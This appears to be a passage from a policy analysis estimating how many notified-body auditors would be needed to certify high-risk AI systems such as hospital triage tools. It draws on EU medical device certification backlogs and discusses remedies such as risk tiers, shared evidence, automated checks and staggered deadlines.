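Designation took years. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals of 18 notified bodies in 2020, 36 in 2022 and 50 in 2024. By the end of 2025 there were 52, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). Meanwhile, applications greatly outnumbered certificates, as a survey of notified bodies by the Austrian National Public Health Institute shows:

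| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 6,130 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 12,247 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 17,540 |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 15,600 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 14,888 |

The last total for applications is slightly lower than the one before because some notified bodies changed how they count.

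Thousands of applications were probably still waiting in February 2026, but the number can't be calculated exactly from these totals. Leaving out 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, and counting only new certificates rather than reissued ones, there were about 23,200 applications and 9,700 certificates, a difference of roughly 13,500. However, manufacturers had withdrawn some of those applications and notified bodies had refused others, and one application can lead to several certificates.

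Certification also takes a long time after the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract. For certificates covering both the quality management system and the product, 51 per cent of notified bodies reported that it took 13 to 18 months, and another 41 per cent reported longer. Reaching a contract took less than two months in 65 per cent of cases.

A shortage of auditors explains only part of this. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which summarises data up to February 2025, reports that the file was with the manufacturer 58 per cent of the time and with the notified body 42 per cent. For a certificate that takes 15 months, that is nearly nine months with the manufacturer and just over six with the notified body. Hiring more assessors would shorten the notified body's share, and might also get clearer questions to the manufacturer sooner.

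Many manufacturers submit poor files. In February 2026 only 14 of the 52 notified bodies considered more than half of the submissions they received to be complete. Notified bodies might blame manufacturers for their own slowness, but the reasons they gave for refusing applications fit the same pattern:

- 30 per cent concerned products outside the notified body's designation.
- 25 per cent concerned incomplete applications.
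- Only 6 per cent concerned a lack of resources at the notified body.

The last figure probably understates the shortage, because busy notified bodies can discourage manufacturers from applying, and the survey doesn't count those cases. The most common reason could also arise with AI, since the new codes will make it easy for a developer to approach an auditor that has the wrong designation.

The EU responded to the backlog by extending its deadlines. Legislators had already postponed the Regulation by a year, from May 2020, because of the pandemic. Most old certificates were then due to expire by May 2024. In 2023 legislators gave products until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if the manufacturer applied by May 2024 and signed a contract by that September. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two surveys.

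The extensions kept useful products in hospitals, but they also let devices stay on sale for years longer before notified bodies had assessed them under the stricter rules. Companies that had paid for an early assessment were put at a disadvantage because slower competitors got more time. If companies expect another extension, they have less reason to get assessed early.

The number of certificates issued each year may now have levelled off. RAPS reports that the total issued by Team-NB's members under the device and diagnostics rules doubled in 2024 but grew by 45 per cent in 2025. Growth slowed mostly because the starting total was larger. The members added 5,565 certificates in 2024 and 5,161 in 2025, a drop of 7 per cent. They may be working at full capacity, or manufacturers may be taking longer now that the deadlines are further away.

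*Medical devices*, by Amand-Eeckhout, reports that the Commission's own evaluation of the device rules found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays for patients, so the Commission proposed ending routine recertification. Legislators have already relaxed the AI Act in part, by postponing its high-risk rules before any system had to comply with them.

### How many systems a group of auditors can handle

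If 20 notified bodies each employed ten assessors, and each assessor spent 200 days a year on audits, they would have 40,000 audit days a year. At 60 days per file, they could handle about 667 files a year. The table shows how much of that time they would need to renew the certificates of 2,000 systems.

| Validity period | Renewals a year | Days needed | Days left for other work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
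| 4 years | 500 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 years | 667 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 2 years | 1,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 too few |
| 1 year | 2,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 too few |

With four-year certificates, the assessors would have time for 167 new systems a year. If each certified system also needed a five-day surveillance audit each year, those audits would take up all of the remaining 10,000 days, so a new product could get a certificate only if an old one left the market.

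Incomplete applications would slow certification for everyone in the queue. If extra questions raised the average review time from 60 to 80 days per file, the same assessors could handle only 500 files a year, which is just enough for the renewals and leaves no time for surveillance.

The earlier estimate that the triage tool's certificate should last about a year did not account for the supply of auditors. Annual renewals for all 2,000 systems would require 600 assessors instead of 200. Without more assessors, the existing ones could spend at most 20 days on each renewal, even if they did nothing else.

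The regime would be hardest to staff at the start. If all 2,000 systems needed a first certificate by the same date, 200 assessors would need three years to audit them. If they began 18 months before the deadline, half of the systems would still lack certificates at the deadline, and the government would have to extend it, remove useful tools from hospitals or accept hurried audits.

Auditors also need some spare time, because applications do not arrive evenly. In a simple queueing model with one assessor, where applications arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average wait before a review begins is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average review length, where *u* is the share of time the assessor is busy. The average wait is therefore three times the average review length if the assessor is busy 75 per cent of the time, and 19 times if the assessor is busy 95 per cent of the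 time.

Waits are much shorter when many assessors share one queue, so 200 people who could each review any system would cope fairly well. Specialisation reduces that advantage. If only three of them understand emergency medicine, the triage company could wait a year while experts in other fields have nothing to do.

### How to relieve a shortage

Legislators can require fewer audits. The 2026 amendments do this for products that need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The AI in such a product no longer counts as high-risk for that reason alone. This exclusion is sensible, because radio interference has little to do with whether the AI is dangerous. A broader cut that exempted a quarter of the 2,000 systems would save 7,500 audit days a year with four-year certificates, but people who depend on those 500 systems would lose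 the outside check. Companies with products close to the boundary would also have more reason to mislabel them, for example by describing medical software as queue management.

Risk tiers are a better way to save time. Suppose the 400 most dangerous systems had a full 60-day renewal every two years, and the other 1,600 had a 20-day renewal every four. The total would be 20,000 days a year instead of 30,000, even though auditors would review the most dangerous systems twice as often. The main drawback is that reviews in the lower tier would be less thorough. Regulators will also put some systems in the wrong tier, so they should move a system up immediately after a serious incident.

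Auditors can avoid repeating work that somebody else has done properly. Under the amended AI Act, a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. If a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must help it comply. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documents, known limitations and access for testing. Such help could save a small triage company a lot of money if it built its next version on a larger company's system.

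The original developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Shared evidence also spreads mistakes. If one auditor wrongly concluded that a language model reads nurses' notes well, the error would carry over to every triage tool built on that model, so an auditor should still test each tool in its own setting.

Automated checks could help most with incomplete files. Software can find missing documents, compare numbers across a long safety case and rerun tests after every update. If this cut the average work per file from 60 to 45 days, the 200 assessors could handle 889 files a year. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* describes a panel discussion of how notified bodies and manufacturers already use AI in such work. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, and its British counterpart treat the adoption of AI in conformity assessment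 as a significant change, which auditors must report to them.

That is a reasonable precaution, because automated review could make auditors overconfident. A program that read only the triage company's files could not have detected that 2,400 patients were missing from them, although an AI agent with access to the hospitals' own counts might well have done so. If the developer and the auditor use the same AI model, they may also overlook the same faults. Developers can also use AI to write much longer safety cases, which would take up some of the time auditors save.

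Mutual recognition saves the most when a company sells in many countries. If the triage company needed separate 60-day audits for the EU, Britain and Australia, recognition could save 120 days. But a country that accepts foreign certificates gives up some control over its own standards, and a company can apply wherever the auditors are most lenient. Common procedures reduce this risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets some uniform requirements for how notified bodies assess devices. Countries could also repeat a sample of one another's audits before agreeing to accept them all.

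Governments could pay part of small companies' fees, but in a shortage this might only lengthen the queue, because more companies would apply to the same assessors. Governments would do better to spend the money on things that auditors and developers lack. For example, a government could pay several hospitals to assemble a secure set of patient records that auditors could use to test every triage tool. The records would need reliable outcomes and good data on ethnicity, and the hospitals would have to keep adding new ones so that developers couldn't train their tools to pass.

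Training more assessors is the only remedy here that adds people, but it reduces capacity at first. Suppose 40 trainees each need 50 days of an experienced assessor's time in their first year. That takes 2,000 days, enough to assess about 33 files. Once qualified, they could handle 133 files a year. If a government waits until the queue is long to start training, the queue will therefore grow slightly before it shrinks. The new assessors may also leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies, so notified bodies would probably have to raise salaries and fees.

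Regulators can also avoid creating a rush. If 2,000 systems all got four-year certificates in the same year, they would all need renewal four years later, three times as many as the assessors could handle. It would be better to require certification for different kinds of system on different dates, starting with the most dangerous, and to vary the length of the first certificates. Some less dangerous systems would then stay on sale without an audit for a few more years, but companies and auditors would know in advance which ones and when they would be audited.
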